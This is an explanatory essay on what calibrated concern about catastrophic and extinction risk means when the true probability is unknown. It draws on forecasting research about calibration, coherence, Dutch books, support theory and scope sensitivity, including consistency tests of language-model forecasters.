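# What counts as calibrated concern when the true probability of a catastrophe is unknown

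## What does it mean for concern about a catastrophe to be calibrated?

People often misjudge rare disasters, and psychologists, educators and campaigners have tried to correct these systematic errors with courses, arguments, new question formats and public messages. Such debiasing programmes need a benchmark to score judgments against. Insurers count house fires, which provides one for that risk. Nobody can count human extinctions or global nuclear wars, because neither has happened, and an extinction would leave no one to record it. A programme can still aim at calibrated concern, meaning a response that fits the size of the risk, but someone has to say what the response should fit when nobody knows the size.

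Suppose a weekend course on global risks raises its participants' median estimate of the probability of human extinction this century from 1% to 5%, and the organisers call this a success. What would have to be true for them to be right?

Unfortunately, credible sources have given estimates close to both numbers. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) for specialists in various dangers and "superforecasters", generalists with a record of accurate short-range forecasts. According to the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median superforecaster put extinction by 2100 at 1% and the median specialist put it at 6%. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) cites a mean of 5% on the prediction platform Metaculus as of March 2026, for extinction or something close to it, and one in six from the philosopher Toby Ord. So the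 course has moved its participants most of the way from the superforecasters' estimate to the specialists', and anyone who trusts the superforecasters will think it did harm. The tournament did not settle who was right. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that after four months of discussion, with incentives to share their best arguments, neither side had materially changed the other's views.

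### Calibration, and why it is not enough

In forecasting, calibration has an exact meaning. Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, explain it with rain: on the days when a calibrated forecaster predicts a 60% chance of rain, it rains 60% of the time. Write $p(x)$ for the forecast on a day with features $x$, and let $y$ be 1 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't. The forecaster is perfectly calibrated if

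$$\mathbb{E}[y \mid p(x) = v] = v$$

for every value $v$ that the forecaster uses. In words: collect all the days that got the forecast $v$, and the share of them with rain equals $v$.

Calibration is a weaker requirement than it sounds. Suppose three forecasters cover the same 100 days, and it rains on 30 of them. The morning sky is dark on 20 days, and it rains on 18 of those. The sky is clear on the other 80, and it rains on 12 of those.

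| Forecaster | Forecast on the 20 dark days | Forecast on the 80 clear days | Calibrated? | Tells the days apart? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 30% | Yes | No |
| B | 90% | 15% | Yes | Yes |
| C | 50% | 5% | No | Yes |

Forecaster A looks up the base rate, the overall frequency of rain, and forecasts a 30% chance every day. It rains on 30% of those days, so A is perfectly calibrated, but the forecast doesn't help anyone decide which days to take a coat. A lacks discrimination, which means giving higher probabilities to likelier events and lower ones to less likely events, even if the probabilities are too high or too low overall. C discriminates well but sets every probability too low. For this reason, the World Meteorological Organization's WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research treats calibration and discrimination as separate attributes of a forecast, and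 notes that forecasting the long-run average doesn't separate events from non-events. The equivalent of A for catastrophes is a person who gives the same small probability to an asteroid strike, an engineered pandemic and a nuclear war. If that number happened to equal the average rate of such events, the person would be calibrated but couldn't use the estimates to decide which catastrophe to prevent.

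A less obvious problem in the table is that A says 30% on a dark morning and B says 90%, yet both are perfectly calibrated. Gopalan and Hu point out that this is not a contradiction, because the two forecasters group the days differently and calibration only concerns averages over a group. A single day therefore has no unique "calibrated" forecast, and neither does a single century. One person could say 1% and another 5%, and each forecast could belong to a perfectly calibrated set.

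Waiting would not help much either. If humanity reaches 2100, the person who said 1% will have given survival a 99% chance, and the person who said 5% will have given it 95%. The ratio of those probabilities is about 1.04, so survival would be almost no evidence for one estimate over the other.

### Coherence, correspondence and the fallback standards

Calibration is one of several tests of a judgment. The psychologist Kenneth Hammond divided these tests into two kinds, correspondence and coherence, and *The uses and abuses of the coherence–correspondence distinction* (Polonioli, 2015) quotes his definitions. Correspondence is the fit between a judgment and the fact it is about. Coherence is "the consistency of the elements of the person's judgment". Probabilities are coherent if they obey the rules of probability, so that the probabilities of the parts add up to that of the whole and no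 event is more likely than a broader event that includes it. A participant who gives extinction from all causes a 1% probability and extinction from AI alone 2% has broken those rules, which we can tell without knowing the true risk.

Researchers have since used both "coherence" and "correspondence" more broadly. Polonioli found "correspondence" applied to speed, economy of effort and even reproductive success, and proposed replacing the pair with a contrast between following rules and reaching goals. The narrow senses are still the useful ones for extinction estimates, because they separate what an evaluator can check today from what nobody can.

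The trouble with coherence is that it comes cheap. Dunwoody (2009), in *Theories of truth as assessment criteria in judgment and decision making*, borrows an example from the psychologist Jonathan Baron: someone who gives heads a probability of .90 and tails .10 is perfectly consistent and wrong about the coin. Published extinction estimates behave the same way. Of the 5% on Metaculus, about 3 percentage points come from AI, which leaves 2 for everything else. Of Ord's 16.7%, about 10 points come from AI, which leaves 6.7. Both sets of numbers add up, and one total is more than three times the other. (How far coherence goes along with accuracy in practice is an empirical matter, and the link appears to be loose.)

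Dunwoody also separates coherence within one person from coherence between people, which is agreement with what others widely accept. A false belief can have the second kind, as the belief that the earth is flat once did. If the course's organisers defend the 5% by pointing out that specialists say 6%, they have shown coherence between people. This indirectly shows correspondence only if the specialists' numbers track the facts.

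*How generalizable is good judgment?* (Mellers, Baker and colleagues, 2017) calls coherence and correspondence the gold standards for evaluating judgment and describes two "silver standards" for use when the facts are unavailable. One is consistency, which means making similar judgments about similar cases. The other is a weakened form of discrimination, which means making different judgments about different cases and can be checked without knowing the outcomes. The paper cites a study in which 27 general practitioners estimated the probability of heart failure for 45 written cases based on real patients. The researchers could not obtain the patients' outcomes, so they included five of the cases twice. A doctor's two estimates for the same case were within 10 percentage points of each other 62% of the time, but they differed by more than 20 points in 13% of the repeats. Differences that large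 show a problem with a doctor's judgment even without outcome data.

The organisers could run the same check by asking their participants again a month later, and by asking about several risks of clearly different sizes. This would expose people who were picking numbers at random, but little else. The weakened test requires only that the answers differ between risks, so a participant who always answers 5% for AI and 1% for asteroids would pass, and so would one who always answers the reverse.

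Dunwoody adds to these a standard from philosophical pragmatism, which judges a belief by whether it helps its holder reach a goal. A poorly calibrated number can meet this standard. The WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research accepts that when missing a rare event would have serious consequences, as with fog at an airport, deliberately forecasting it too often may be justified despite the false alarms. Someone could defend the 5% estimate on those grounds without believing that the probability is 5%.

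### The four parts of concern

The discussion so far has covered only probability, but the organisers want more than that from their participants. Concern, in the full sense, has four parts: how likely a person thinks the event is, how bad they think it would be, how much they worry about it, and what priority they give to preventing it. A person can easily rate high on one of these and low on another.

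Someone might have an estimate of the probability of global nuclear war that is as good as anyone's, but picture the result as two ruined cities, as in 1945, and so underestimate how bad it would be by orders of magnitude. Someone else might understand the scale of the destruction but think the war is almost certain to happen within the decade, on no particular evidence.

People can get both of those judgments right and still worry too much or too little. Two people may both accept a 1% risk of extinction and agree that it would be the worst thing ever to happen, yet one can't sleep and the other feels nothing. The one who feels nothing may still have the more sensible priorities, because priority also depends on what prevention can achieve. Suppose the best available measure would cut a 5% risk by a fiftieth, and a measure that costs the same would cut a 1% risk in half. The first removes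 0.1 percentage points of risk and the second removes 0.5, so the money should go to the smaller risk. A participant who learned the right probabilities on the course and then ranked the dangers by them would wrongly put the 5% risk first.

Only the probability can be calibrated in the strict sense. Badness depends partly on facts (how many people would die) and partly on values (how much it matters that no one would come after them). Worry and priority can only be in or out of proportion to the probability and badness, because they don't describe the world and so can't be accurate or inaccurate.

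Evaluators do not always separate perceived risk from readiness to act. *Some Criteria for Evaluating Risk Messages* (Weinstein and Sandman, 1993) sets out seven tests for messages about the size of a risk, illustrated with messages about radon gas in homes. One test is whether people who face a larger hazard perceive the risk as greater "and/or" show more readiness to act than people who face a smaller one. A message can therefore pass by making people readier to act without changing how large they think the risk is. This may be harmless for radon, because householders can check their impressions against measurements, but a frightening film about extinction could pass without teaching viewers anything about the risk. It is also quite possible that some of the course's participants wrote 5% because they felt more worried than before, in which case the change in their number reflects a change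 in worry rather than in their estimate of the risk.

### Three readings of "the true probability"

The organisers might reply that none of this matters because the true probability is unknown and the course brought people closer to it. That reply assumes that a true probability exists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) distinguishes three main concepts of probability, and the reply means something different under each.

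**An unknown physical chance.** A radium atom has a certain chance of decaying within a given period, whatever anyone thinks about it, and perhaps the world has a certain chance of losing its human population by 2100. The philosopher David Lewis proposed a principle that connects such chances to belief. In simplified form, it is $C(A \mid ch(A) = x) = x$, which means that a reasonable person's confidence $C$ in $A$, given that the chance of $A$ is $x$, is also $x$. A person who doesn't know the chance has to average the possible values, weighting each by their confidence in it. If someone is 80% confident that the chance of extinction is 0.5% and 20% confident that it is 23%, their estimate should be 0.8 × 0.5% + 0.2 × 23% = 5%.

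This 5% is certain to miss the true chance, which on the person's own view is either 0.5% or 23%. So even if a true chance exists, closeness to it is a poor test of the estimate. A better test is whether the course gave people good grounds for the weights, here 80% and 20%. Frequencies can't supply the weights directly, because each century happens only once. Similarly, a coin tossed once lands heads either 0% or 100% of the time, however biased it is. Philosophers call this the problem of the single case.

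**The "true probability" can mean the probability that the evidence supports.** Detectives can ask how strongly the clues point to the butler, and the answer doesn't seem to depend on physics or on what the detectives believe. The philosopher Timothy Williamson defends probabilities of this kind. On this reading, an estimate can be wrong today, whatever happens by 2100, and everyone can be wrong at once. The course succeeded if what it taught supports a figure near 5% and participants moved for that reason, rather than because of the lecturer's tone of voice.

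This looks like the right question to ask of a course, but it is hard to answer. Williamson declines to give a procedure for measuring evidential probabilities, and other philosophers doubt that they exist. The tournament is also discouraging. If a body of evidence supports exactly one number, the specialists and superforecasters should have converged after sharing their arguments for four months, unless one side was reasoning badly or they still held different evidence. Karger and colleagues suspect that bad reasoning was at least partly responsible, with participants looking for evidence to confirm what they already thought on questions where any embarrassing feedback was far in the future.

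On one view, a probability expresses a personal belief, and there is no further fact for it to match. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti opened a treatise by stating that probability does not exist. Costa (2026) argues in *What De Finetti Really Meant When He Said "Probability Does Not Exist"* that he was rejecting only the idea that probability is an objective property of the world, though readers often think he was denying probability itself. The statistician David Spiegelhalter makes a similar argument about everyday events in *Probability Probably Doesn't Exist*, published in Scientific American. A forecast of tomorrow's temperature can be checked against a thermometer, but there is no "probability-ometer" for checking a 70% chance of rain.

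On this reading the organisers' reply fails, because there was never a true number for the group to approach. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a person who obeys the rules of probability and updates correctly may still hold opinions that anyone would call crazy. In its most permissive form, the view has no counterpart of truth by which to fault them. But Dawid (2018), in *Bruno de Finetti's Objectivity*, stresses that de Finetti did not take "subjective" to mean "anything goes". One forecaster can be better than another, and the way to find out is to score their probabilities against what happens.

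Calibration is then a property of all of a forecaster's predictions taken together. Under Spiegelhalter's preferred definition, adapted from Alan Turing, a forecaster is calibrated if events happen on 70% of the occasions when they give a 70% forecast. A 5% estimate of extinction can be grouped with the same person's other 5% forecasts, such as those about elections and epidemics. Whether a good record on those forecasts is evidence about extinction is a separate and difficult question.

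An evaluator can start work without choosing between these three philosophies. Under all of them, a participant needs reasons for the number, and the move from 1% to 5% isn't an improvement merely because the number went up.

### Errors in both directions

Raising concern improves calibration only when people underrate a catastrophe, and only until they start to overrate it. *High impact low probability events* (McMillan, Pescaroli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 109 papers, reports that people tend either to overestimate how often such events occur or to dismiss them entirely. Organisations lean towards dismissal, and spend their limited resources on milder events that look more likely.

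Whether people underestimate or overestimate a risk plausibly depends a lot on timing. An event seems more likely when people can easily think of examples, so they neglect the risk after a long period without a disaster and overestimate it in the weeks after a flood or a reactor accident. A course that reliably raises concern would then help in the quiet years but worsen the overestimate just after a disaster, when people are most likely to sign up.

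Within one group, some people can be too concerned and others not concerned enough, and the median doesn't show this. Imagine five participants whose estimates start at 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 4% and 15%. A course that alarms them might multiply every estimate by five, giving 0.5%, 2.5%, 5%, 20% and 75%. A course that gets them to weigh the same evidence might bring them to 3%, 4%, 5%, 5% and 6%. Both courses move the median from 1% to 5%, but the second lowers the highest estimate from 15% to 6%. Organisers who define success as raised concern would count that participant as the second course's only failure.

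## How much does internal consistency show?

The organisers of the weekend course can test participants' coherence during the course itself. They only need to ask several questions whose answers are related by the rules of probability, then look for combinations of answers that violate those rules.

### Checks that need no known frequency

| Rule | Answers that break it |
|---|---|
| The probabilities of exclusive causes add up to the total | Five causes of extinction at 3, 3, 5, 4 and 3%, extinction from any cause at 6% |
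| Extinction is no likelier than a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity | Extinction 4%, catastrophe 3% |
| The risk by 2050 is no higher than the risk by 2100 | 5% by 2050, 3% by 2100 |
| Two events together are no likelier than either one alone | Nuclear war 10%, nuclear war and a worldwide famine 15% |
| An event and its opposite add up to 100% | Extinction 5%, survival 90% |

Psychologists use the same checks on everyday dangers. *Cognitive Abilities, Monitoring Confidence, and Control Thresholds Explain Individual Differences* describes a 20-point test in which people rate the probability of ten events, such as their own death in a terrorist attack, over the next year and over the next five years. People earn ten points by rating events no likelier over one year than over five. Another six points are for nested events (death in a terrorist attack can't be likelier than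 death from any cause), and four are for events and their opposites. So 16 of the 20 points only require people to put the numbers in the right order. Someone who gives death by terrorism a 40% chance in the next year, 40% over five years, and death from any cause slightly more would lose none of those 16 points.

The probabilities of the separate causes have to add up to the total probability of extinction only if each possible extinction is counted under one cause, such as the first to strike. If the organisers instead ask how likely each danger is to *contribute* to extinction, a nuclear war and the famine that follows it both count. The total then only has to lie between 5%, the probability of the largest single cause, and 18%, the sum, so the answers in the top row of the table are coherent. An evaluator who expected an exact sum would wrongly judge them inconsistent.

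### Why the parts outgrow the whole

When people judge the parts of an event separately, their probabilities tend to add up to more than the probability they give the whole, which breaks the addition rule. *Support Theory* (Tversky and Koehler, 1994) proposed that the judged probability of an event can depend on how it is described. "Death in an accident" already includes drowning, electrocution and car crashes, but people tend to give it a higher probability when the question lists them. Experiments in the paper confirmed that listing an event's parts, called unpacking, raises its judged probability, and that unpacking the alternative lowers it.

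This is a problem for anyone who teaches people about global risks. A lecture that goes through engineered pandemics, nuclear war, AI and asteroids one by one is an unpacked description of extinction, and it could raise participants' estimates even if they already knew about every item. A lecture on the ways humanity might survive (vaccines, refuges, arms treaties) could lower them just as easily. Some of the increase may still be legitimate. A participant who had never thought about engineered pandemics might learn about them from the list and move from 1% to 5%, but one who had already thought about them might make the same move without learning anything.

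The effect also has exceptions. Support theory implies that the judged probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 100%. *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, by Idson, Krantz and colleagues, reports experiments in which the sum was sometimes above 100% and sometimes below it. An evaluator therefore can't apply a standard discount to everyone's numbers.

### One incoherent set and several repairs

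Suppose a participant assigns probabilities of 3, 3, 5, 4 and 3% to five mutually exclusive causes of extinction this century, the last being "anything else". Asked separately about extinction from any cause, the participant says 6%. The five probabilities add up to 18%, which is 12 percentage points higher. What should the participant have said?

A common approach is to find the coherent set that is closest to the original answers. Collins, Mandel and colleagues (2023), in *The Wisdom of the Coherent*, describe the procedure, which minimises the squared changes. If $p_i$ are the stated probabilities of the causes, and $y_i$ and $t$ are the repaired causes and total, it minimises

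$$\sum_{i=1}^{5}(y_i - p_i)^2 + (t - 0.06)^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{i=1}^{5} y_i = t.$$

The six numbers share the gap equally. Each cause falls by 2 points and the total rises by 2, which gives 1, 1, 3, 2 and 1% with a total of 8%. But this is only one of many coherent sets that the participant could adopt:

| Repair | Five causes (%) | Total (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (original answers) | 3, 3, 5, 4, 3 | 6 |
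| Least squares | 1, 1, 3, 2, 1 | 8 |
| Divide every cause by three | 1, 1, 1.7, 1.3, 1 | 6 |
| Raise only the total | 3, 3, 5, 4, 3 | 18 |
| Change all six numbers by the same ratio | 1.7, 1.7, 2.9, 2.3, 1.7 | 10.4 |

If the participant thought hard about the total and rushed through the causes, it makes sense to keep the 6% and lower every cause. If they thought hard about each cause and then guessed the total, it makes sense to triple the total. The choice determines whether they become less worried about each cause or much more worried about extinction. Least squares compromises by treating all six answers as equally reliable. It also gives a 2-point change the same weight everywhere, although 2 points is two-thirds of a 3% risk and only a third of a 6% risk. The rules of probability don't require either assumption.

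*Perception of Risk and Terrorism-Related Behavior Change* reports that people who did worse on probabilistic reasoning tasks tended to see the risk of terrorism as higher. This is a correlation between people, so it doesn't show that correcting one person's incoherent estimates would make them less worried. The participant in the example could learn the addition rule, apply it correctly to the five causes, and conclude that the risk of extinction is 18%.

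Coherence also doesn't limit errors that affect every number equally. Dividing the least-squares answers by ten gives 0.1, 0.1, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1% for the causes and 0.8% for the total. The set is still coherent as long as the probability of survival rises from 92% to 99.2%. The two totals differ by a factor of ten, which is a larger ratio than the one between the superforecasters and the specialists in the 2022 tournament.

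### Why some coherent set is always better

Coherence doesn't tell people which numbers to pick, but the traditional reason to want it is that it protects them from combinations of bets they are certain to lose. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, explain a theorem of de Finetti's: a set of probabilities is coherent if and only if nobody can construct a "Dutch book" against it, meaning a combination of bets at those odds that makes a profit whatever happens. A bookmaker could do this to the participant above by selling them five tickets for a total of 18 cents, each paying $1 if a particular cause brings about extinction, and buying from them a ticket for 6 cents that pays $1 on extinction from any cause. The payouts cancel in every case, and the bookmaker keeps 12 cents.

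The obvious drawback is that nobody could collect on a bet about extinction. The philosopher James Joyce (2009), in *Accuracy and Coherence*, develops an argument that needs no bets. It starts from a measure of inaccuracy, which penalises a probability for being far from 1 if the event happens and far from 0 if it doesn't. Joyce's claim is that for any incoherent set of probabilities, there is a coherent set that is strictly more accurate in every possible world. He adds that no coherent set suffers the same fate. (Joyce concedes that his original 1998 version of the argument assumed more about the measure of inaccuracy than it needed to, and did not adequately defend the second claim.)

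The participant's answers show how this works. Take the sum of the squared errors on all six questions as the penalty, so that lower is better:

| Set | Penalty if humanity survives | Penalty if the first cause on the list ends it |
|---|---|---|
| Original, total 6% | 0.0104 | 1.8304 |
| Least squares, total 8% | 0.0080 | 1.8280 |
| Lower causes, total 6% | 0.0044 | 1.8644 |
| Higher total, 18% | 0.0392 | 1.6192 |
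| Least squares divided by ten, total 0.8% | 0.0001 | 1.9821 |

The least-squares set beats the original by exactly 0.0024 in both columns, and it would do the same if any of the other four causes ended humanity. This isn't a coincidence. Treat each set of six answers as a point $p$ in space. All the coherent sets lie on a flat surface, and so does every possible outcome $v$, because the addition rule holds for what actually happens. The original answers lie off the surface, and the least-squares repair $q$ is the point directly below them. Pythagoras's theorem then gives

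$$\|p - v\|^2 = \|p - q\|^2 + \|q - v\|^2,$$

so the original is always worse by $\|p - q\|^2 = 6 \times 0.02^2 = 0.0024$.

The other coherent sets in the table do better than the original in one column and worse in the other. The table's guaranteed improvement isn't the only one possible. Causes of 1.2, 1.2, 3.2, 2.2 and 1.2% with a total of 9% also beat the original answers whether or not humanity survives the century. So the participant knows that the original answers were a mistake, but still has no reason to prefer 8% to 0.8%. The 0.8% set is more accurate if humanity survives and less accurate if it doesn't, so choosing between them depends on the probability of survival, which the participant was trying to estimate to begin with.

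### The case against caring about coherence

The psychologists Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig (2016), in *How Bad Is Incoherence?*, deny that coherence is a universal benchmark of rationality. They imagine someone who is 99% sure that HIV does not cause AIDS and 1% sure that it does. These beliefs are coherent but disastrous. The South African government held a similar view, and by one estimate its failure to provide timely treatment led to about 330,000 deaths. Someone who gives a 99.9% probability to HIV causing AIDS and 1% to it not causing AIDS is incoherent, but would have supported the treatment.

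This is compatible with Joyce's result, because the incoherent person could do better still with 99.45% and 0.55%, whatever the truth about HIV. But it is a serious problem for a debiasing programme that measures success mainly by coherence, because the AIDS denier would get a perfect score and the person who was nearly right would get a lower one.

Arkes and colleagues also argue that there is little evidence that incoherence leaves people worse off. They searched 107 articles for cases of someone repeatedly exploiting a person with circular preferences and found none. A second search covered preference reversals, in which people choose one lottery over another but put a higher price on the one they rejected. Only four of 1,036 articles tested whether people lost out as a result, and in all four, trading against the participants quickly reduced the reversals or the resulting losses. In one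 experiment, the rate of reversals fell from 33% to under 5% after nine rounds.

They also object that useful rules of thumb can violate coherence and that full coherence is often too hard to compute. Five dangers, each of which may or may not occur, have 32 possible combinations, and thirty have over a billion. The computing problem matters less for a course that asks six questions.

According to Mellers and colleagues, defenders of coherence reply that these mistakes might not matter much if people made them only in artificial laboratory tasks, but professionals also make them on familiar tasks where their reputations are at stake. That shows the errors are real, though not that they do harm. The searches for harm seem weaker than they first appear, since almost none of the articles on preference reversals tested for it. In the four that did, someone exploited the participants' mistakes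 round after round. People don't get this kind of repeated feedback on human extinction, so there is little reason to expect them to correct their estimates as the participants corrected their mistakes.

None of this answers the AIDS denier example. Defending coherence as a useful sign of good judgment, rather than just a logical requirement, requires showing that people like the denier are unusual and that coherent people are generally more accurate.

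### Are coherent people more accurate?

Studies from the 1980s and 1990s mostly found a weak link between coherence and accuracy, or none. Collins and colleagues suspect the studies were too small to detect one. They also point out that the measure of accuracy squared each error, so overestimates and underestimates both counted, while the measure of coherence averaged the errors and let them cancel. Someone whose estimates for the parts added up to 10 points more than their estimate for the whole on one question, and 10 points less on the next, would have looked perfectly coherent.

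Mellers and colleagues started with people of known accuracy and tested their coherence. In one survey, 67 superforecasters, 90 less accurate forecasters and 186 undergraduates attempted five problems that require Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence. One problem was to find the probability that someone who tests positive for HIV has it, if 10 people in 1,000 have HIV and all test positive, and 40 of the others also test positive. The answer is 10 out of 50, or 20%. The superforecasters got this right 78% of the time, compared with 49% for the other forecasters and 44% for the undergraduates. On a harder problem about dice and urns, the three groups scored 34%, 13% and 5%. Superforecasters who got a problem wrong were usually about as far off as anyone else.

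A score combining coherence with the "silver standards" of consistency and discrimination correlated at 0.60 with being a superforecaster in this survey and at 0.46 in an earlier one. The three skills correlated only weakly with each other, at 0.20 on average. The superforecasters' results could also have other explanations, since they had worked in elite teams and were more intelligent than the average forecaster, while the comparison forecasters had worked alone and had no training in probabilistic reasoning.

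Ho, Budescu and Himmelstein (2025), in *Measuring probabilistic coherence to identify superior forecasters*, provide more direct evidence. They developed the Coherence Forecasting Scale, a questionnaire on how well people understand and apply rules like the ones above. Across three forecasting tournaments, people who scored higher on the scale made more accurate forecasts, and the scale predicted accuracy better than any other personal or demographic measure the researchers collected. In earlier work on the scale, Ho and Budescu (2020) found a correlation of −0.41 between scores and forecasting error among 243 users of Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site. The scores therefore accounted for only about 17% of the variation in error, though that is a lot for a short questionnaire.

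The skill that the scale measures may be a sign of other good habits. Ho and Budescu found that scores were related to open-minded thinking and to a tendency to reflect before answering. The organisers could take about ten minutes to teach participants to make five numbers add up to a sixth, but this would be unlikely to make them forecast as well as people who had scored well without coaching.

Coherence can also help decide whose answers to trust. Collins and colleagues reanalysed data from 58 undergraduates who had judged sets of related statements on 60 topics, for instance that Neil Armstrong was the first man on the moon, that Buzz Aldrin was, and that one or the other was. They gave more weight to people whose answers on a topic came closer to adding up. With the most favourable of many combinations of formula and group size, this reduced the error of the group's average by 21.4% compared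 with a simple average. In data from 2,858 people who had estimated missing probabilities about the turtles on a fictional island, the most favourable combination reduced the error by 38.0%.

When the researchers weighted people by their coherence on the *other* topics, most of the gains in the general-knowledge data disappeared. Coherence about the moon landing, for example, indicated knowledge of the moon landing but little about what people knew on other topics. The turtle data included four people who answered 50% to every question. Their answers were coherent by accident, and the formulas that favoured coherence most strongly gave them so much weight that larger groups sometimes did worse than smaller ones.

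Researchers can run much larger tests on language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. Andrews and Sarkar asked 15 models 14 logically related questions about a stock's next-day return, for each of 100 combinations of stock and date. They measured incoherence by the profit a Dutch book would guarantee. The models' rankings by coherence and by accuracy had a correlation of 0.91. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) also reports strong correlations. But a more capable model may simply be better at both, so making a given model more coherent might not make it more accurate.

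Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, tested this by repairing a model's forecasts and scoring the results. The measure was the Brier score, the average squared difference between forecast and outcome:

| Repair | Remaining inconsistency | Change in Brier score (negative is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest consistent set | None | −2.79% |
| Language model with no special training | None | +3.98% |
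| Language model trained to use the reasoning behind each forecast | Some | −9.32% |

Perfect consistency made the forecasts slightly better or slightly worse, depending on how the researchers achieved it. The most accurate method left some inconsistency in place. Its advantage came largely from access to the reasoning, without which the improvement shrank to 2.67%. This suggests that asking the participant how they arrived at 18% and 6% would be more useful than running the numbers through a formula. The organisers could then find out whether the participant forgot some causes when estimating the total or exaggerated each cause when considering it alone.

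### From questions with answers to tail risks

All of this evidence comes from questions whose answers could eventually be checked. Whether it applies to forecasts of extinction depends on why coherence and accuracy are correlated, and Collins and colleagues suggest two reasons.

One reason coherence goes with accuracy is that people who know the answer are automatically coherent. Someone who knows that Armstrong was first will give probabilities of 100% for Armstrong, 0% for Aldrin and 100% for one or the other, which add up. Nobody knows in this sense whether humanity will survive until 2100, so a coherent answer can't be a sign that someone does. The other reason is that some questions, like the turtle problems, supply all the numbers needed to calculate the answer, so people who follow the rules get it right. Questions about extinction don't supply those numbers. Collins and colleagues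 expect both mechanisms to help in ordinary forecasting, and a virologist presumably knows something relevant about pandemics, so the link may not vanish completely. But it would be wrong to assume that it is equally strong for extinction.

The usual measure of incoherence is the distance in percentage points between the original answers and the nearest coherent set, so it also has the technical problem that the same mistake scores lower when the numbers are smaller. For the participant who gave 3, 3, 5, 4 and 3% with a total of 6%, the distance is about 4.9 points. For a second participant whose numbers were a hundred times smaller (0.03, 0.03, 0.05, 0.04 and 0.03%, with a total of 0.06%), it would be only 0.049 points. Weighting the group's answers by coherence would therefore favor the second participant just for giving smaller numbers. Someone who answered 0% for all five causes and for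 the total would get the most weight of all, much like the people who answered 50% to everything about the turtles.

FutureSearch's *The best forecasters agree with themselves* takes the most optimistic view. It compares nine AI forecasting agents and finds a rank correlation of 0.85 between consistency and accuracy. Its measure of consistency goes beyond the rules of probability, which it says only very bad forecasters break. For example, an agent might give an 8% chance that Russia invades a European country other than Ukraine and a 7% chance that it invades Austria. These forecasts are coherent, but they imply that Austria would very likely be the target of any such invasion, which is absurd. FutureSearch argues that the same approach could help identify good forecasters on 30-year questions, although its own questions resolved within weeks or months.

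Its argument is that forecasts can be consistent and wrong only if each one is defensible on its own and they all err in a coordinated direction, which is hard to do. That seems plausible for a thousand questions about elections, wars and prices, but much less so for extinction, where a single assumption can affect every estimate. Suppose someone's estimates of extinction risk from nuclear war, pandemics and asteroids all depend on how likely a few scattered survivors would be to rebuild. If that person is too pessimistic about the survivors, all the estimates will be too high but still consistent with each other.

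## Should concern grow in proportion to the size of the risk?

A participant can obey every rule of probability and still respond to a small risk and a huge one in the same way. Evaluators check for this with tests of scope sensitivity, in which they change the size of the risk and see whether the answer changes too. They may vary the time span or the number of deaths. Probability theory strongly constrains how the answer should change with the time span, but how it should change with the number of deaths depends on ethics and attitudes to risk, so a response that looks far too small may be defensible.

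### Longer time spans

Suppose an event has the same probability $h$ of happening in each year, given that it hasn't happened yet. The chance of getting through one year without it is $1 - h$, and the chance of getting through $T$ years is $(1 - h)^T$. The probability that it happens at some point in those years is therefore

$$P(T) = 1 - (1 - h)^T.$$

*Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) shows how a yearly risk of nuclear war compounds. If the risk is 1% a year, the risk over a century is 63.4%. Adding the yearly figures gives 100%, which is too high, and averaging them gives 1%, which is far too low. People more often err on the low side. When the probabilities are small, scaling the risk in proportion to time is nearly right. For example, a participant who puts extinction at 5% over 100 years,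 and thinks the hazard is constant, should say about 1.3% for 25 years and 9.75% for 200.

The hazard doesn't have to be constant. Someone who thinks the next few decades are the most dangerous could consistently say 4% for 25 years and 5% for 100. If the hazard can vary, logic only requires that the longer period not get the lower probability, which is one of the coherence checks described earlier. But giving nearly the same probability for both periods implies that most of the risk falls in the first 25 years, which people may not believe.

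The psychologist Barbara Mellers tested this on forecasters early in the Syrian civil war. Some of them gave the probability that the Assad regime would fall within three months, and others gave the probability for six months. Regular forecasters said 40% for three months and 41% for six. Taken together, those averages imply that a regime with a 40% chance of falling in the first three months would, if it survived them, have less than a 2% chance of falling in the next three. A constant hazard would have taken the 40% to 64%. Superforecasters said 15% and 24%, close to the 28% that a constant hazard implies. No one saw both questions, so they can't have been adjusting a second answer to fit their first. (The regular forecasters' result is unusually bad. On other questions they took some account of scope, though not enough.)

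Mellers and colleagues list scope sensitivity among the skills that superforecasters acquired, which suggests that people can learn it. In a class published by Edge (2015), the psychologist Philip Tetlock described awareness of scope insensitivity as an important part of forecaster training. It's less clear that a weekend of training would be enough, since *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* concludes that superforecasters are "partly discovered and partly created".

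Tetlock also collected some evidence on a question much closer to extinction. In 1997 he asked 34 forecasters, 11 of them specialists in nuclear proliferation, how likely it was that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat over various periods. The table compares each group's average answers with what its ten-year answer would imply if the annual risk were constant.

| | 10 years | 25 years | 50 years | 100 years |
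|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists | 5% | 11% | 29% | 40% |
| Constant hazard, starting from 5% | 5% | 12% | 23% | 40% |
| Other forecasters | 13% | 18% | 30% | 42% |
| Constant hazard, starting from 13% | 13% | 29% | 50% | 75% |

The specialists appear to do very well, and the others appear not to have allowed for how long a century is. However, averages can be misleading here. Suppose half the members of a group think there is no risk, the other half put it at 26% per decade, and everyone applies the formula perfectly. Their average answers would be 13%, 26%, 39% and 48%. These rise much less steeply than the figures in the bottom row of the table, although nobody in the group has made a mistake. One person who gives each view a 50% chance would produce the same answers. An evaluator who applied the formula to that person's ten-year answer would penalise them for being unsure about the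 hazard.

The groups were also small, and the answer scale went up in steps of 10 percentage points, so anyone who thought the risk was 3% had to write 0% or 10%.

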